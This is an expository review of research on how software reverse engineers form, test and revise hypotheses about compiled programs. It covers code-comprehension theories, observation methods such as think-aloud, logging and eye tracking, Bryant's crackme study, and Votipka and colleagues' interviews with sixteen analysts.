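# Observational studies of how software reverse engineers form and revise hypotheses

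## Compiled programs, hypotheses and ways of watching analysts

Software reverse engineering means finding out what a program does without access to its source code. Security analysts do it to learn what malware does to the machines it infects, or to find flaws in products whose makers keep their code private. Usually they have only the binary, the compiled program in machine code. They come to understand it by forming beliefs about its parts, such as that one function decrypts something and another checks a licence, and some of these beliefs are wrong. Since 2012 researchers have interviewed reverse engineers, had them think aloud, logged their clicks and tracked their eyes to learn how they form beliefs about a program, how they test them, and what makes them drop them. The findings also bear on attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks, where researchers likewise have a working system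 but no account of how it works inside.

### What a binary keeps and what the tools show

A programmer writes source code in a language such as C, with names for functions and variables and comments for colleagues. A compiler translates it into the numeric instructions that a processor executes. The processor doesn't need the comments, so the compiler drops them, and companies that ship software usually strip out most of the names as well. The program also loses layers of abstraction. Brown, Mulder and Mulder (2024) point out in *Toward Improving Binary Program Comprehension via Embodied Immersion* that programmers rely on these layers because a large program is too complex for one mind to hold, and that the analyst has to rebuild them.

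Some information survives compilation. The binary still contains numeric constants and the text strings that the program prints or compares, such as error messages and file names. The names of functions that the program calls from shared libraries or the operating system also generally remain, because the system needs them to connect the calls. The binary also preserves control flow, the branches, loops and calls that determine which instructions run next. Control flow links basic blocks, which are runs of instructions with one entry and one exit. Malware authors often try to hide even this information.

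Analysts study a program by reading it (static analysis) and by running it (dynamic analysis). For static analysis they use a disassembler, which turns machine code into assembly, a readable notation with roughly one line per instruction. They often also use a decompiler, which produces approximate C-like code with placeholder names. A call graph is a diagram of which functions call which, and a cross-reference list gives every place in the code that uses a particular function, string or variable. For dynamic analysis they typically use a debugger, which lets them pause the program at a chosen instruction (a breakpoint) and look at the contents of memory.

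Static tools make mistakes. Brown and colleagues stress that disassembly introduces errors because code and data are mixed together in a binary, and that these errors carry over into everything built on the disassembly, including the call graph and the decompiled code. Rice's theorem also sets a theoretical limit, since no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A debugger gives much firmer facts, but only about the run the analyst tried.

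### A worked example: one error string

Suppose an analyst wants to know how the software of a data logger recognises a damaged record. (The program is invented, the steps are ordinary.) One of the strings in the binary is "bad checksum in record". The cross-reference list contains a single use of it, inside a function that the disassembler has labelled sub_401980, after its address. The decompiler produces this:

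```c
int sub_401980(unsigned char *a1, int a2)
{
  unsigned int v3 = 0xFFFFFFFF;
  for (int i = 8; i < a2 - 4; i++) {
    v3 ^= a1[i];
    for (int j = 0; j < 8; j++)
      v3 = (v3 & 1) ? (v3 >> 1) ^ 0xEDB88320 : v3 >> 1;
  }
  if (~v3 != *(unsigned int *)(a1 + a2 - 4)) {
    fprintf(stderr, "bad checksum in record\n");
    return -1;
  }
  return 0;
}
```

The function receives the address of some bytes (a1) and their number (a2). It combines the bytes one after another into a running value, v3, and compares the result with the last four bytes. If the two differ, it prints the message and returns an error. The message string and the constant 0xEDB88320, which many analysts recognise from the common checksum CRC-32, are beacons, which are recognisable signs in code that suggest what the code does.

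The analyst now has a hypothesis, a belief held open to test, that this function rejects any record that has changed since the program saved it. To test it, the analyst takes a good file, changes one byte in the middle of a record, sets a breakpoint on the comparison and runs the program. The two values differ and the message appears, which supports the hypothesis. The analyst then tries again, changing the third byte of the record, and the function accepts it. The analyst could already have seen why in the loop, which begins at i = 8 and so leaves the first eight bytes, presumably a header, out of the checksum.

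The analyst therefore revises the hypothesis, renames the function to check_body_crc32 and a1 and a2 to record and length, and adds a comment that the header has no protection. Names, types and comments that an analyst adds are called annotations. The new function name appears in every function that calls this one, and it affects how the analyst reads them. If the analyst had named the function check_record after the first test, the misleading name would have appeared in all of those functions too.

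*An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an analyst who sees a call to strcpy, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits. The analyst may suspect a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets outside data overwrite neighbouring memory, and will then check whether input of unlimited length can reach the call. In another example, an analyst sees a request for a secure random number next to several bit-shift operations and assumes that the function does cryptography, without reading it line by line.

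### Brooks, Letovsky and Klein

The analyst in the example started from a clue and worked upwards. In 1983, Ruven Brooks put forward the first theory of code reading as a process driven by hypotheses, in which the reader works downwards. According to von Mayrhauser and Vans's *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* (1995), Brooks proposed that a programmer maps a real-world problem such as inventory onto code, by way of intermediate fields such as accounting and mathematics, and that a reader has to reconstruct those mappings.

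*Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension* (Tiemens, 1989) describes comprehension as a series of steps. The reader forms a primary hypothesis almost at once, sometimes from the program's name alone, such as "this program produces invoices". From it the reader derives increasingly specific hypotheses until one concerns something visible in the code, then searches for beacons. For the hypothesis "this part sorts a list", a typical beacon is a pair of loops that compare two elements and swap them. Once satisfied, the reader "binds" the hypothesis to those lines, which now count as explained, and returns to whichever hypothesis is still open. Comprehension is complete when the reader has bound all the code, each part to one hypothesis.

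Brooks allowed for three kinds of failure. The reader may find no code that supports the hypothesis, one piece of code may fit several hypotheses, or some code may fit none. The reader can then change the hypothesis or reinterpret the code. Brooks expected readers mostly to reinterpret, because people can seldom think of many alternatives that would explain the same behaviour. For example, a reader who sees numbers come out in ascending order will go on believing that the program sorts them even after failing to find the code that does it. This is perhaps the most interesting part of the theory for anyone studying analysts, because it implies that people hold on to hypotheses longer than the evidence warrants.

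The evidence for beacons comes from experiments by Susan Wiedenbeck, in which programmers briefly studied a short program and then recalled it. Experts recalled 77% of the beacon lines and 47% of the others, while novices recalled 13% and 30%. Tiemens notes that the novices' 30% is inflated because they tended to remember the program from the top down, while many beacons were deep inside it, and because bare markers such as "begin" and "end" counted as ordinary lines. A later study by Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (2002), *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers*, used other methods and also found that experienced programmers concentrate on the important areas of a program while novices hardly discriminate between areas. These results are decent support for the claim that experts pick out certain lines, but a recall test can't show whether they use those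 lines to confirm a hypothesis they already hold, as Brooks thought.

In 1986, Stanley Letovsky called hypotheses conjectures and sorted them by the question they answer. A why conjecture concerns the purpose of something in the code, a how conjecture concerns the way the program reaches a goal, and a what conjecture concerns the kind of thing a variable or function is. In the data-logger example, "this is a checksum function" is a what conjecture, "the program detects damage by comparing checksums" is a how conjecture, and any guess about why the loop skips eight bytes is a why conjecture. Conjectures range from wild guesses to near certainties. Letovsky also dropped the idea that readers work in a fixed direction. In his account, they work down from goals or up from code, depending on which they think will teach them more at that moment.

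Von Mayrhauser and Vans agree with Letovsky on the direction of reading, having observed programmers switch between top-down and bottom-up. They objected that a reader's picture of a program can change without any hypothesis, for instance through systematic reading. They also noted that Brooks had based his theory on self-observation, and that most of the others relied on experiments with programs of fewer than 900 lines. Only one experiment in their survey used a program of more than 40,000 lines.

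The psychologist Gary Klein studied a different problem, how experienced people make decisions under time pressure. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, report that experts in the field rarely describe weighing one option against another. They recognise a situation as typical, and this recognition brings goals, cues to watch, expectations and a usual response. This process, recognition-primed decision-making, has three forms. In the simplest, the expert just acts, as when a fire commander realises that a fire in a laundry chute has spread through the top floor and calls a second alarm. In the second, the expert first imagines carrying out the response. In the third, the expert rejects the usual response and takes up the next one. A commander trying to lift an unconscious woman from an overpass thought of the standard harness, saw that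 it would not work, rejected a second piece of standard equipment and settled on a ladder belt, without ever comparing the three.

Klein's theory concerns actions, such as which function an analyst opens next, and Brooks's concerns beliefs, such as what the analyst thinks that function does, so they don't compete directly. Both hold that people seldom have several candidates in mind at once, but they differ on how much deliberate checking to expect. Klein expects very little when the situation looks familiar. Klein and MacGregor acknowledge that this can go wrong. In their example, a battle commander sees a few enemy moves that resemble an earlier attack, ignores what else the moves might mean, and reacts to the wrong thing.

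It is an open question how much of this applies to binaries. The programmers in the older experiments could read source code, often with documentation. Votipka and colleagues point out that reverse engineers usually have neither, can't ask the developers, and are often looking for a flaw to exploit, whereas an ordinary programmer wants to fix or extend the code. Their study still borrows the terms "hypotheses", "beacons" and "decisions" from this literature, and most other studies of analysts have done something similar.

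### Five ways of observing an analyst

Researchers cannot observe analysts' beliefs directly, so they infer them from what analysts say or do. Their choice of method strongly influences which beliefs they find.

The Critical Decision Method, which Klein and colleagues developed in interviews with fire commanders, relies on the expert's memory. The interviewer picks a recent, non-routine incident, lets the expert tell the story without interruption, and then goes back over it, asking what the expert noticed at each point, what changed their reading of the situation, and what else they might have done. Interviewers choose non-routine incidents because experts handle routine ones automatically and have little to say about them, while in a wholly novel case the expert is a novice like everyone else.

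Votipka and colleagues adapted the method for reverse engineers. Each participant chose a program they had recently worked on, shared their screen, opened the same tools and repeated the original steps, while the interviewer asked why they had suspected something and how they had checked it. Re-enactment improves on a plain interview because an analyst may repeat a habitual step that they would never think to mention. It also lets researchers study work on real programs, which had originally taken from several hours to weeks, too long to observe directly.

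An analyst who re-enacts a job already knows how it ended. Sessions in Votipka and colleagues' study averaged 70 minutes, so analysts had to leave out most of the original work, probably starting with the beliefs that led nowhere. The researchers tried to counter this by asking explicitly about dead ends. They thought that re-enactment had little effect on the results, partly because the interviewer's probing would reveal subconscious actions. Klein and MacGregor's warnings give some reason to doubt this. They note that vivid and recent events come to mind most easily and, in discussing think-aloud studies, that "why" questions can lead people to give reasons they never had. Re-enactment is good for learning what kinds of hypotheses analysts form and what prompts them, but it provides weak evidence of how often analysts are wrong or how long they stay wrong.

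Concurrent thinking aloud avoids the problem of hindsight because people say what they are thinking while they work, before they know whether they are right. It can record guesses that an interview a month later would miss. In retrospective thinking aloud, people report their thoughts just afterwards, and some of the trouble with memory returns. Letovsky and Soloway (1986) used the concurrent form in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*. They videotaped six professional programmers adding a "restore" command to a small personnel database, about 300 lines of well-documented Fortran, and prompted them whenever they fell silent. One programmer, copying code from the "delete" routine, came to a line that added one to a count of changes and asked aloud, "Is restoring a record a change? I guess so." The guess was sensible but wrong. The program used the count to decide whether it needed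 to save the database at the end, and undoing a deletion should have lowered it. The line that would have revealed this was in another part of the program.

The same study shows the limits of the method. Another line, which set a record pointer to zero, served an obscure purpose elsewhere in the program. Four of the six participants reacted to it visibly. One traced the data forward until the purpose became clear, and another, more experienced, immediately gave a plausible but incorrect explanation from the documentation. The two who didn't react read past the line and said nothing. Letovsky and Soloway rightly refuse to count that silence as understanding, since it might also be confusion or inattention. Silence is also most common where data would be most useful for testing the theories, because, as Klein and MacGregor note, people doing familiar tasks work quickly and automatically and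 find it hard to explain themselves. An expert who recognises a checksum in half a second may have nothing to report. Transcripts also take so long to analyse that samples stay very small.

Activity logs don't require analysts to talk. Zhang, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *reAnalyst*, argue that interviews and written reports depend too much on people's memory, answering style and willingness to disclose what they did. They build on software by Claire Taylor that runs in the background during a session and records screenshots, keystrokes, mouse clicks, open windows and running processes, whatever tools the analyst uses. When Zhang and colleagues annotated such recordings by hand, each minute of activity took them more than a minute, and they couldn't outsource the job because it requires an understanding of reverse engineering. Their system analyzes the screenshots automatically and extracts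 higher-level events, such as that a certain function was on screen between two times or that the participant renamed a variable.

A log is the best available record of when an analyst did something, and logging can continue for days. Renaming events are the most useful part of a log for studying beliefs, because an analyst who types check_body_crc32 has committed to a claim about what the code does. Logs don't record beliefs that the analyst never types. If someone opens a function, looks at it for two minutes and closes it, they may have rejected a hypothesis, confirmed one, or taken a break. Taylor's software lets participants type short notes about what they are doing, which helps but brings back some of the self-reporting that logs were supposed to replace.

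Eye tracking shows where on the screen a person was looking. A camera and an infrared light record fixations, when the eyes rest on something, and saccades, the rapid jumps between them. This is useful for studying beacons because it can show that an expert went straight to a constant without ever mentioning it, but the precision of eye tracking is limited. In *How programmers read regular code*, Jbara and Feitelson used a tracker accurate to between half a degree and one degree. At a viewing distance of 60 centimetres, one degree is about a centimetre on the screen, or a couple of lines of code. They gave each of their twenty participants only one program, because people in a pilot study had found it hard to keep their gaze on the screen through two. These conditions are very different from those of an analyst who spends a week on a piece of malware.

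Jbara and Feitelson asked participants afterwards how they had approached the code, and in some cases the answer did not fit the gaze data. Gaze data and recollection measure different things, and either can mislead. A person can look at one line while thinking about another, and can sincerely misremember where they spent their effort. A long fixation means that something held the reader's attention, but the cause could equally be interest, difficulty or doubt.

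The restricted focus viewer tracks attention without a camera. It blurs everything on the screen except the part the participant selects, so researchers can see from each selection what the participant wanted to read next. Mantovani and colleagues built a web-based disassembler of this kind for the RE-Mind study, with only one basic block readable at a time, and used it to log dozens of analysts. The data are far cleaner than general-purpose logs or gaze recordings. They show which blocks an analyst chose to skip, which is good evidence that the analyst judged them unimportant, but the reason for that judgement has to come from another source.

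Seeing only one block at a time is an unnatural way to work. Reverse engineers normally have several blocks in view and compare them, but here they must remember the one they have just left. An analyst who reopens a block may therefore be checking a hypothesis, or may simply have forgotten what the block contained. Zhang and colleagues add that a purpose-built disassembler has fewer features than the commercial tools analysts use, and that researchers mostly can't add this kind of logging to those tools.

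## Bryant's sense-making study and the reports of attack teams

Brooks, Letovsky and their successors studied people reading source code, while Bryant (2012) tried to build a theory from people reading assembly. His doctoral dissertation at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, *Understanding How Reverse Engineers Make Sense of Programs from Assembly Language Representations*, treats reverse engineering as sensemaking, psychologists' term for working out what the elements of a situation mean and which of them matter. Bryant recorded himself on an easy task, interviewed five experts, and then watched four reverse engineers attempt a harder one.

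The easy task was a crackme, a program written for others to reverse-engineer. Part of the challenge was to remove the splash screen that appeared at startup. Bryant stepped through the program in a debugger until the screen appeared, and saw that the program had just called ShowWindow, a Windows function. He restarted, paused at the call, and watched the screen appear again as he stepped past it. Then he changed a nearby instruction so that the program jumped over the call, and the screen no longer appeared. This last step is the best test of whether the call displays the screen, because the first two show only that they occur together. Removing the screen took 13 minutes, including saving the change to disk.

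Bryant thought aloud throughout the session, divided the transcript into 680 segments and classed 121 of them as hypotheses. Fifty of these concerned a property of some object in the code ("should be 74 or 75"), and only 18 identified what an object was. So most of the hypotheses were very small, and he could probably settle many of them within a line or two. But Bryant designed the study, was its analyst and was the only person who coded the transcript, so this is one person's account of his own thinking.

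### What five experts said about their assumptions

The five experts had between six and twelve years of experience and worked for the US government or its contractors. Each interview lasted about two hours. The experts said that they begin with the question the client wants answered and ignore large parts of the program that are irrelevant to it. They rated finishing quickly above understanding the program in detail. This differs a lot from Brooks's account, in which comprehension is complete once the reader has explained all the code.

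The experts form some hypotheses before reading any code. They look at which library and system functions a program imports, form an idea of what it might do, and then search for that behaviour. One said, for example, that calls to library functions known to be unsafe suggest the program may contain exploitable flaws. Analysts may also have to drop an assumption without having searched for evidence against it, as when a program they assumed had no code to resist debugging quits as soon as they open it in a debugger.

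All five experts said they set up small experiments to test their assumptions, and one thought that novices trust their tools more than experts do. They also described "a sixth sense" for being on the wrong path. One contrasted this with other reverse engineers, who "beat down a path until it's dead". Brooks would have expected nearly everyone to persist like this. The interviews don't show which behaviour is more common, since the experts were describing their own habits, and people are more likely to notice stubbornness in others. Most of Bryant's 24 questions asked about goals, cues and skills in general, so the answers are better evidence of what experts think they do than of what happened on a particular job.

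### Four analysts and a serial number

Bryant planned for up to 25 participants in his observational study, but only four volunteered, all from organisations around Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. They averaged a year and a half of reverse engineering and about seven years of programming, so they were much less experienced than the people he had interviewed. Bryant sat out of sight, recorded their screens and voices, and reminded them to keep talking when they fell silent.

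He gave them another crackme, Angler, which accepts or rejects a name and serial number that the user types. The participants had to work out the rule and write a method for producing a valid serial number for any name. The program computes an even number from each of the first four characters of the name, finds two primes that add up to each number, and joins the primes with dashes. The check runs through 27 basic blocks and looks like a long series of arbitrary comparisons to a reader who misses how the rule works.

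Bryant divided the task into eight steps, from understanding the goal to writing the key generator. Nobody had finished when time ran out. Participant A was on the second step, B on the third and C on the sixth, and D had just begun the seventh. A didn't know the disassembler well and spent much of the session trying to get it to show the assembly code.

### The seven steps of the model

Bryant's model describes the analyst's work as a loop. The analyst sets a goal, which may be a piece of information or a state they want the program to reach, plans how to get there, and carries out the plan. In "sensing", they read something off the screen, such as a number or a label. In "interpreting", they connect it with something they already know. They then update their knowledge, usually by condensing several observations into one statement, such as "So, that function gets called". They may derive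 a hypothesis from this statement, which supplies the next goal.

Experience matters mainly when the analyst interprets what they see. An analyst who comes across a call to GetDlgItemText will expect to find the user's typed input there only if they know Windows programming.

The loop has no separate step for checking a hypothesis, or for keeping, refining or replacing it. To test a belief, the analyst goes through the loop again with the test as the goal, and any revision happens when they update their knowledge. This is a reasonable way to describe the work, but Bryant classed each segment of speech under one of the seven steps, so he had no code for confirming or dropping a belief. An assumption or a question counted as a hypothesis, and a statement drawn from relevant information counted as updated knowledge, so a confident mistake could count as updated knowledge too. The evidence on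 revision is therefore in Bryant's descriptions of the sessions, not in his statistics.

Participant C's session contains the fullest example. C started from the text "Cyclops", the name of Angler's author, and followed a cross-reference to a function that seemed to set up the program's window. C labelled it "initializeDialog" and set a breakpoint after it, hoping to catch the program waiting for input. A message box appeared, but the program wasn't waiting. C got lost, started the reasoning over, and worked out that some function must respond when the user clicks a button.

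C then came to a function that, after some reading of Microsoft's documentation, seemed to handle the user's text. C abandoned this belief after tracing through the code, judging that it was a logical algorithm but probably had nothing to do with the text box. Further down was a format string, a template for text, which suggested that the program expected a serial number in a particular layout. C planned to set breakpoints, type something into the box and see whether this code ever ran. C found the call to GetDlgItemText but didn't know what it returned, so C looked it up, restarted the program and confirmed that it left a pointer to a piece of text on the stack, the program's working memory. C took that text to be the serial number, which led C to the code that checks it.

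C dropped the first belief after reading the code, apparently without running a test, but settled on the second only after watching the program run. C needed less evidence to give up a guess than to accept one, which seems sensible when a guess takes little effort to make and other candidates are available. C had also formed the first guess from very little evidence.

A computer error destroyed the recording of Participant B's session, so the account rests on Bryant's notes. B first looked for a correct serial number stored in the program. After one search at a promising address found nothing useful, B correctly concluded that the program must construct the number instead. B then stepped into a function, apparently without noticing that it belonged to Windows and not to Angler. Seeing a piece of text that mentioned a user profile, B wrongly decided that the program was creating a file to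 read the serial number from, and spent most of the session on a Windows routine for processing file names.

Bryant argues that A and B failed because they lacked the knowledge to form hypotheses, so they had no goals for seeking information and got stuck. This fits A, but it doesn't fit B so well, because B had a hypothesis and was stuck partly because of it. To change their mind, B would first have had to notice that the addresses on the screen belonged to a Windows library. An analyst can have a testable belief about a program and still fail to test it because they are mistaken about where in the program they are.

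### What the counts can bear

Bryant left out A's transcript as uninformative and had lost B's, so the statistical part of the theory rests on 592 segments from C and D. A second coder independently classed 173 of these, and the two coders agreed well. Their average Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and on which 1 is perfect, was 0.82, and for hypotheses it was 0.92. This means that someone other than Bryant can use the categories. However, the categories came largely from earlier literature, so being able to sort speech into them is no evidence that thinking comes in these seven steps. The data could show the order in which the steps occurred.

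For this Bryant counted which kind of segment followed which, and drew the common transitions as a loop. The arrow from hypothesis to goal, the one that makes the process driven by hypotheses, has a "transition probability" of 0.24. The label is misleading. His formula averages two shares, the share of hypotheses that a goal followed and the share of goals that a hypothesis preceded. The raw counts are more informative:

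| What came straight after a hypothesis | Participant C | Participant D |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | 6 | 7 |
| A plan, or carrying one out | 7 | 3 |
| Sensing information | 6 | 5 |
| Interpreting information | 9 | 1 |
| Updating knowledge | 2 | 2 |
| Another hypothesis | 19 | 2 |
| Total | 49 | 20 |

C stated a goal immediately after 12% of their hypotheses, and D after 35%. C tended to produce several hypotheses in a row, which D hardly ever did. Bryant's claim that analysts deduce hypotheses from newly updated knowledge is also weakly supported. Only 12 of the 70 hypotheses came directly after a segment in which the analyst updated their knowledge, while 14 came directly after the analyst had simply read something off the screen. These counts are a crude test, since a goal can follow two sentences later and analysts don't say everything they think. Still, they support the loop less than the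 diagram suggests.

Bryant also tested whether C's and D's transitions could come from one underlying process. The statistic was 202, against a critical value of about 64. He read this as some evidence for a shared process, but it seems to be evidence against one, because the formula adds up squared differences between the two analysts and a large value means that they differ. Bryant, Mills and colleagues omit the test from their 2012 conference paper on this study, *Eliciting a Sensemaking Process from Verbal Protocols of Reverse Engineers*, and warn that two participants can't support inferences about reverse engineers in general.

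The descriptions of the sessions also suggest two different approaches. D assumed almost at once that the program must use a system function to read the serial number, listed the functions it called, found GetDlgItemText and went straight to the relevant code. This is close to what Klein calls recognition. C reached the same place by following clues upwards from the code. D voiced fewer than half as many hypotheses as C and got further, though D then spent a long time translating the algorithm by hand and lost track more than once. D may just have said fewer hypotheses aloud, and a comparison of two people cannot separate skill from talkativeness, so the difference does not show that better analysts need fewer hypotheses.

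Bryant's sessions show that an analyst can abandon a belief from reading alone, and that another can spend most of a session on a mistaken one. With so few participants, they can't show how often either happens or whether experience changes it, particularly as the experts were never observed. The choice of task further limits how widely the findings apply. People who attempt a crackme know that it contains a check someone meant them to find, whereas an analyst with an unknown binary may be looking for something that isn't there. Bryant's work is most useful as a source of questions for larger studies, including the later interview study by Votipka and colleagues.

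### Programs built to resist analysis

Bryant chose a program without code protections, which are measures that block or delay reverse engineering and tampering, because breaking them takes specialised knowledge. Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues (2017) studied attacks on protected code in *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks*. Professional attackers are difficult to recruit for experiments, but a European research project called Aspire gave the researchers access to penetration testers, people paid to attack software to find its weaknesses, at three companies. The researchers qualitatively analysed three reports of attacks on protected industrial code, but did not watch the testers work.

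They sorted the work into four main activities: understanding the program, building the attack, choosing and customising tools, and working around or defeating protections. A tester who can get around a protection may never need to know how it works, much as Bryant's experts skipped code irrelevant to their question.

Protected code also requires analysts to form hypotheses about whether their tools show the real program, a question that hardly arose with Angler. Bryant's experts said that the usual assumptions generally fail with malware and protected software. The code may be encrypted until it runs, and a malicious program may change the information the tools report and lead the analyst down what one expert called "a rabbit hole". Checking a belief against the disassembly is then a weak test, because the disassembly may be wrong too. A working attack is a better test. If a tester predicts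 that a certain change will disable a licence check, and it does, any errors in the tester's belief didn't matter for that purpose.

Like re-enactments, the reports are affected by hindsight. Professionals also write them to explain an attack to someone else, so they may not present findings in the order they were made. The three reports are good evidence for the range of tasks professional attackers have to do, but weak evidence for how many wrong hypotheses they considered.

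*Understanding the behaviour of hackers while performing attack tasks*, the longer version of the study by Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues, added a public challenge. The professionals aimed for automated attacks that would work the same way every time, while the practitioners in the challenge preferred to save effort and try many different manual tasks. This could affect how explicit their beliefs had to be. To automate an attack, a tester must state exactly which bytes to change and when, whereas someone trying things by hand can succeed without quite knowing why. The two groups worked in different settings, though, and professionals have reasons to want repeatable results that are unrelated to skill or ways of thinking.

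## Votipka's sixteen interviews and the three phases of analysis

Bryant observed four fairly inexperienced people working on one puzzle he had picked, whereas Votipka and colleagues studied experienced analysts who chose their own programs. Between October 2018 and January 2019, they had sixteen analysts re-enact a recent job, and from the recordings they built a model with three phases. The analyst gets an overview of the program, scans the parts that look promising, and experiments to answer particular questions, then returns to scanning with the results. Votipka and colleagues presented the final version at the USENIX Security conference in August 2020.

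### Sixteen analysts and their own programs

The researchers recruited through conferences, forums for reverse-engineering tools, teams that enter hacking contests, and companies that run bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws). Of the 68 people who answered a screening questionnaire, 42 had at least three years' experience and rated their own skill at three or more out of five. The researchers contacted these 42 in random order and stopped after sixteen interviews, when no new themes were coming up. The sixteen participants had three to 21 years of experience, with an average of about nine. Eleven mainly looked for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit), four analysed malware, and one did both.

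Five participants showed the interviewer a piece of malware, three a system program, three an application and two a device's firmware. The other three used challenge programs, small exercises like Bryant's crackme, because their real work was confidential. The interviewer asked these three what they would have done differently with a larger program. One analyst couldn't share their screen for technical reasons.

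The interviewer had six years of professional reverse engineering experience, so he could understand the jargon and follow up on details. He asked about hypotheses, decisions, beacons and "simulation methods", the researchers' term for any way of reading or running code to find out what it does.

Two researchers coded three of the interviews together and the other thirteen independently. They compared notes after every three interviews and revised their categories until Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, reached 0.8. They sorted each hypothesis by type (what some code does, what a variable holds, whether there is a vulnerability) and by its basis (the structure of the data, behaviour the analyst had observed in full, or past experience). The alpha measures agreement on labels like these. The researchers derived the three phases later by grouping the labels,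 so the alpha isn't evidence that other coders would have arrived at the same phases.

The interviewer took his topics from theories of code reading and expert decision-making and asked directly about hypotheses and beacons, so finding them gives little independent support to Brooks's or Klein's theories. The study is much more informative about which clues analysts use in a binary and how they choose between reading the code and running it.

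### Overview: finding a place to start

None of the sixteen reverse engineers knew how their program was organised when they started. Seven could guess from experience what it did, two had a short description and two knew its user interface. Someone who opens a secure messaging app, for example, can assume that it encrypts messages but won't know which algorithm it uses or where in the code to find it.

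Fifteen of the sixteen began by listing the strings in the program and the library and system functions that it calls. Seven of them looked for something they already expected to be there. P08V searched the firmware of a router for "httpd", a common name for a web server, because such devices often contain a watchdog program with a lot of configuration details. (Votipka and colleagues label participants by number and specialty. V stands for vulnerabilities, M for malware and B for both.)

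Seven analysts also ran the program at this stage, just to see what it did. P13V started an application, and a pop-up told him that the free version had limited features. He noticed that there was nowhere to type an access code and hypothesized that the program checked its licence over the web. To test this, he searched the disassembly for the text of the pop-up, since he expected the check to be close to the code that displays it.

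A few analysts looked at other information, such as the size of each function, the date and type of the file, or the protections against attack that the compiler had added. This information can save work by ruling things out. P04V now checks early whether a program loads at a different address each time it runs, because if it does, an attacker must find the address before exploiting most other flaws. He said he had been "burned in the past" by not checking, and had to abandon a long line of work and start over.

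The two malware analysts who described unpacking did it before the overview phase. Packed malware keeps its real code scrambled until it runs, so a list of its strings would be nearly meaningless before unpacking.

Votipka and colleagues argue that the overview phase is specific to reverse engineering, because a programmer who has to fix a bug or change a feature usually knows roughly which code is involved. This is plausible, though they didn't interview ordinary programmers for comparison.

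### Cross-references as leads and as reasons to skip

A list of strings becomes useful only when the analyst finds the code that uses them. All fifteen analysts who listed strings and calls did so in a disassembler, which shows cross-references to that code after a few clicks, rather than with the command-line program that prints a file's strings without links. P03V said that if she knew a piece of malware opened a file, she would look for an imported function that could do this, then find where the program calls it.

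This works best when there are few cross-references. If only one function uses a string, the string leads straight to it, as with P13V's pop-up. A function used throughout the program gives little information about any particular place, and some analysts ignore functions with many cross-references. P16M avoids any function with a hundred, assuming it is probably something like an error check from the compiler.

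P16M was guessing a function's purpose from its number of cross-references, without opening the function. The rule must save a lot of time, since compilers and standard libraries fill binaries with code that has little to do with the analyst's question. But malware authors often encrypt their strings and call one decryption function wherever the program needs a string. Such a function can have hundreds of cross-references, and understanding it makes the rest of the program far easier to read. P16M is a malware analyst and may well make exceptions, but he didn't mention any.

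Analysts with no leads use other crude rules. P03V said she goes to the largest functions, if she can tell the program's own code from library code. Fourteen analysts relied on experience to decide where to look, and all sixteen had simple strategies for when experience didn't help. P04V, for instance, has a list of iPhone system functions that developers often misuse and goes through it in order. Relying on experience is roughly what Klein would expect of experts, who act on recognition when a situation looks familiar.

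A bad rule can cause an analyst to never read important code. Re-enactment is a poor way to discover such mistakes, because an analyst who skipped an important function the first time will usually skip it again in front of the interviewer.

### Scanning: a connectivity check and four paths

In the phase that Votipka and colleagues call sub-component scanning, analysts skim the functions they identified during the overview. P08V said he avoids reading line by line because "it's really easy to get caught in the weeds". Fifteen analysts looked for strings and fifteen for library and system calls. Eleven used constants, and eleven used variable names if the program still had any.

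They also used clues that programmers with source code seldom need. Thirteen analysts recognised patterns in the control flow, eight drew conclusions from the compiler's choice of instructions, and six considered when a function runs in relation to the others. In the router firmware, P08V found code that compared one variable with a series of constants and returned a different number for each. He guessed that it identified the product it was running on, since he had seen manufacturers write one firmware for several models. He also thought another function cleaned up before the program closed, because it ran after the main one.

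Some beacons led reverse engineers to doubt an earlier belief. While studying malware, P02V noticed a call to GetProcAddress, a Windows function that lets a program look up other functions by name while it runs. He suspected that the malware was using it to build its own table of functions. If so, the list of imports from the overview would be incomplete and would probably lack the most incriminating calls.

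The best example of scanning is P11M's reading of code from a botnet, a network of infected computers under an attacker's control. The code was uncompiled JavaScript, so its strings and calls were readable, although the variables had meaningless names such as "ttw". P11M first recognised three web addresses, for Microsoft, Google and Bing, which almost any computer with an internet connection can reach. He then saw calls that open a connection to each address and send a request. Near the end, the function compares a number with the constant 1388534400 and returns the number if it is larger. P11M inferred that the function returns a nonzero value when a connection succeeds. He had often seen malware test whether it was online, and concluded that this function did the same.

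The code does do this, but it also converts the date in the server's reply to seconds since the start of 1970 and compares the result with 1388534400, which is midnight (UTC) on 1 January 2014. The function therefore returns the current time according to Microsoft, Google or Bing. The malware may need a clock that the owner of the infected computer can't change, or the date may only show that a real server replied. P11M's hypothesis explains the addresses and the calls but not the date.

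In Brooks's terms, P11M had bound the whole function to a hypothesis that explained only part of it. That could have been good enough for his purpose, and he may have noticed the date without mentioning it. But if he had named the function check_connection, a colleague who saw the name elsewhere would not have expected it to return a time.

Eight analysts followed particular data, and seven followed particular paths through the code. P02V did both in a program where the main function sets aside memory for a variable x, calls a function named id_alloc, and then reads x. If id_alloc could return without writing to x, the program would read whatever was already in that memory. P02V hypothesized that such a path existed, and he followed each route through id_alloc on the control-flow graph from the bottom up.

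| Path through id_alloc | Does it write to x? | Value returned | What happens in the main function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Not relevant | It reads a proper value |
| 2 | Yes | Not relevant | It reads a proper value |
| 3 | No | −1 | It exits before reading x |
| 4 | No | −1 | It exits before reading x |

After checking for writes, P02V still had two paths that fitted his hypothesis. He had seen that the main function exits whenever id_alloc returns −1, so he checked what those two paths return. Both return −1, which ruled out the flaw.

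Running the program wouldn't have settled this question, because each run follows a single path and P02V needed to know about all of them. How much evidence an analyst needs before giving up a belief depends partly on what the belief claims. Participant C in Bryant's study needed less evidence to give up a guess than to accept one. P02V needed more, because one working path would have proved him right, while dropping the hypothesis meant eliminating all four.

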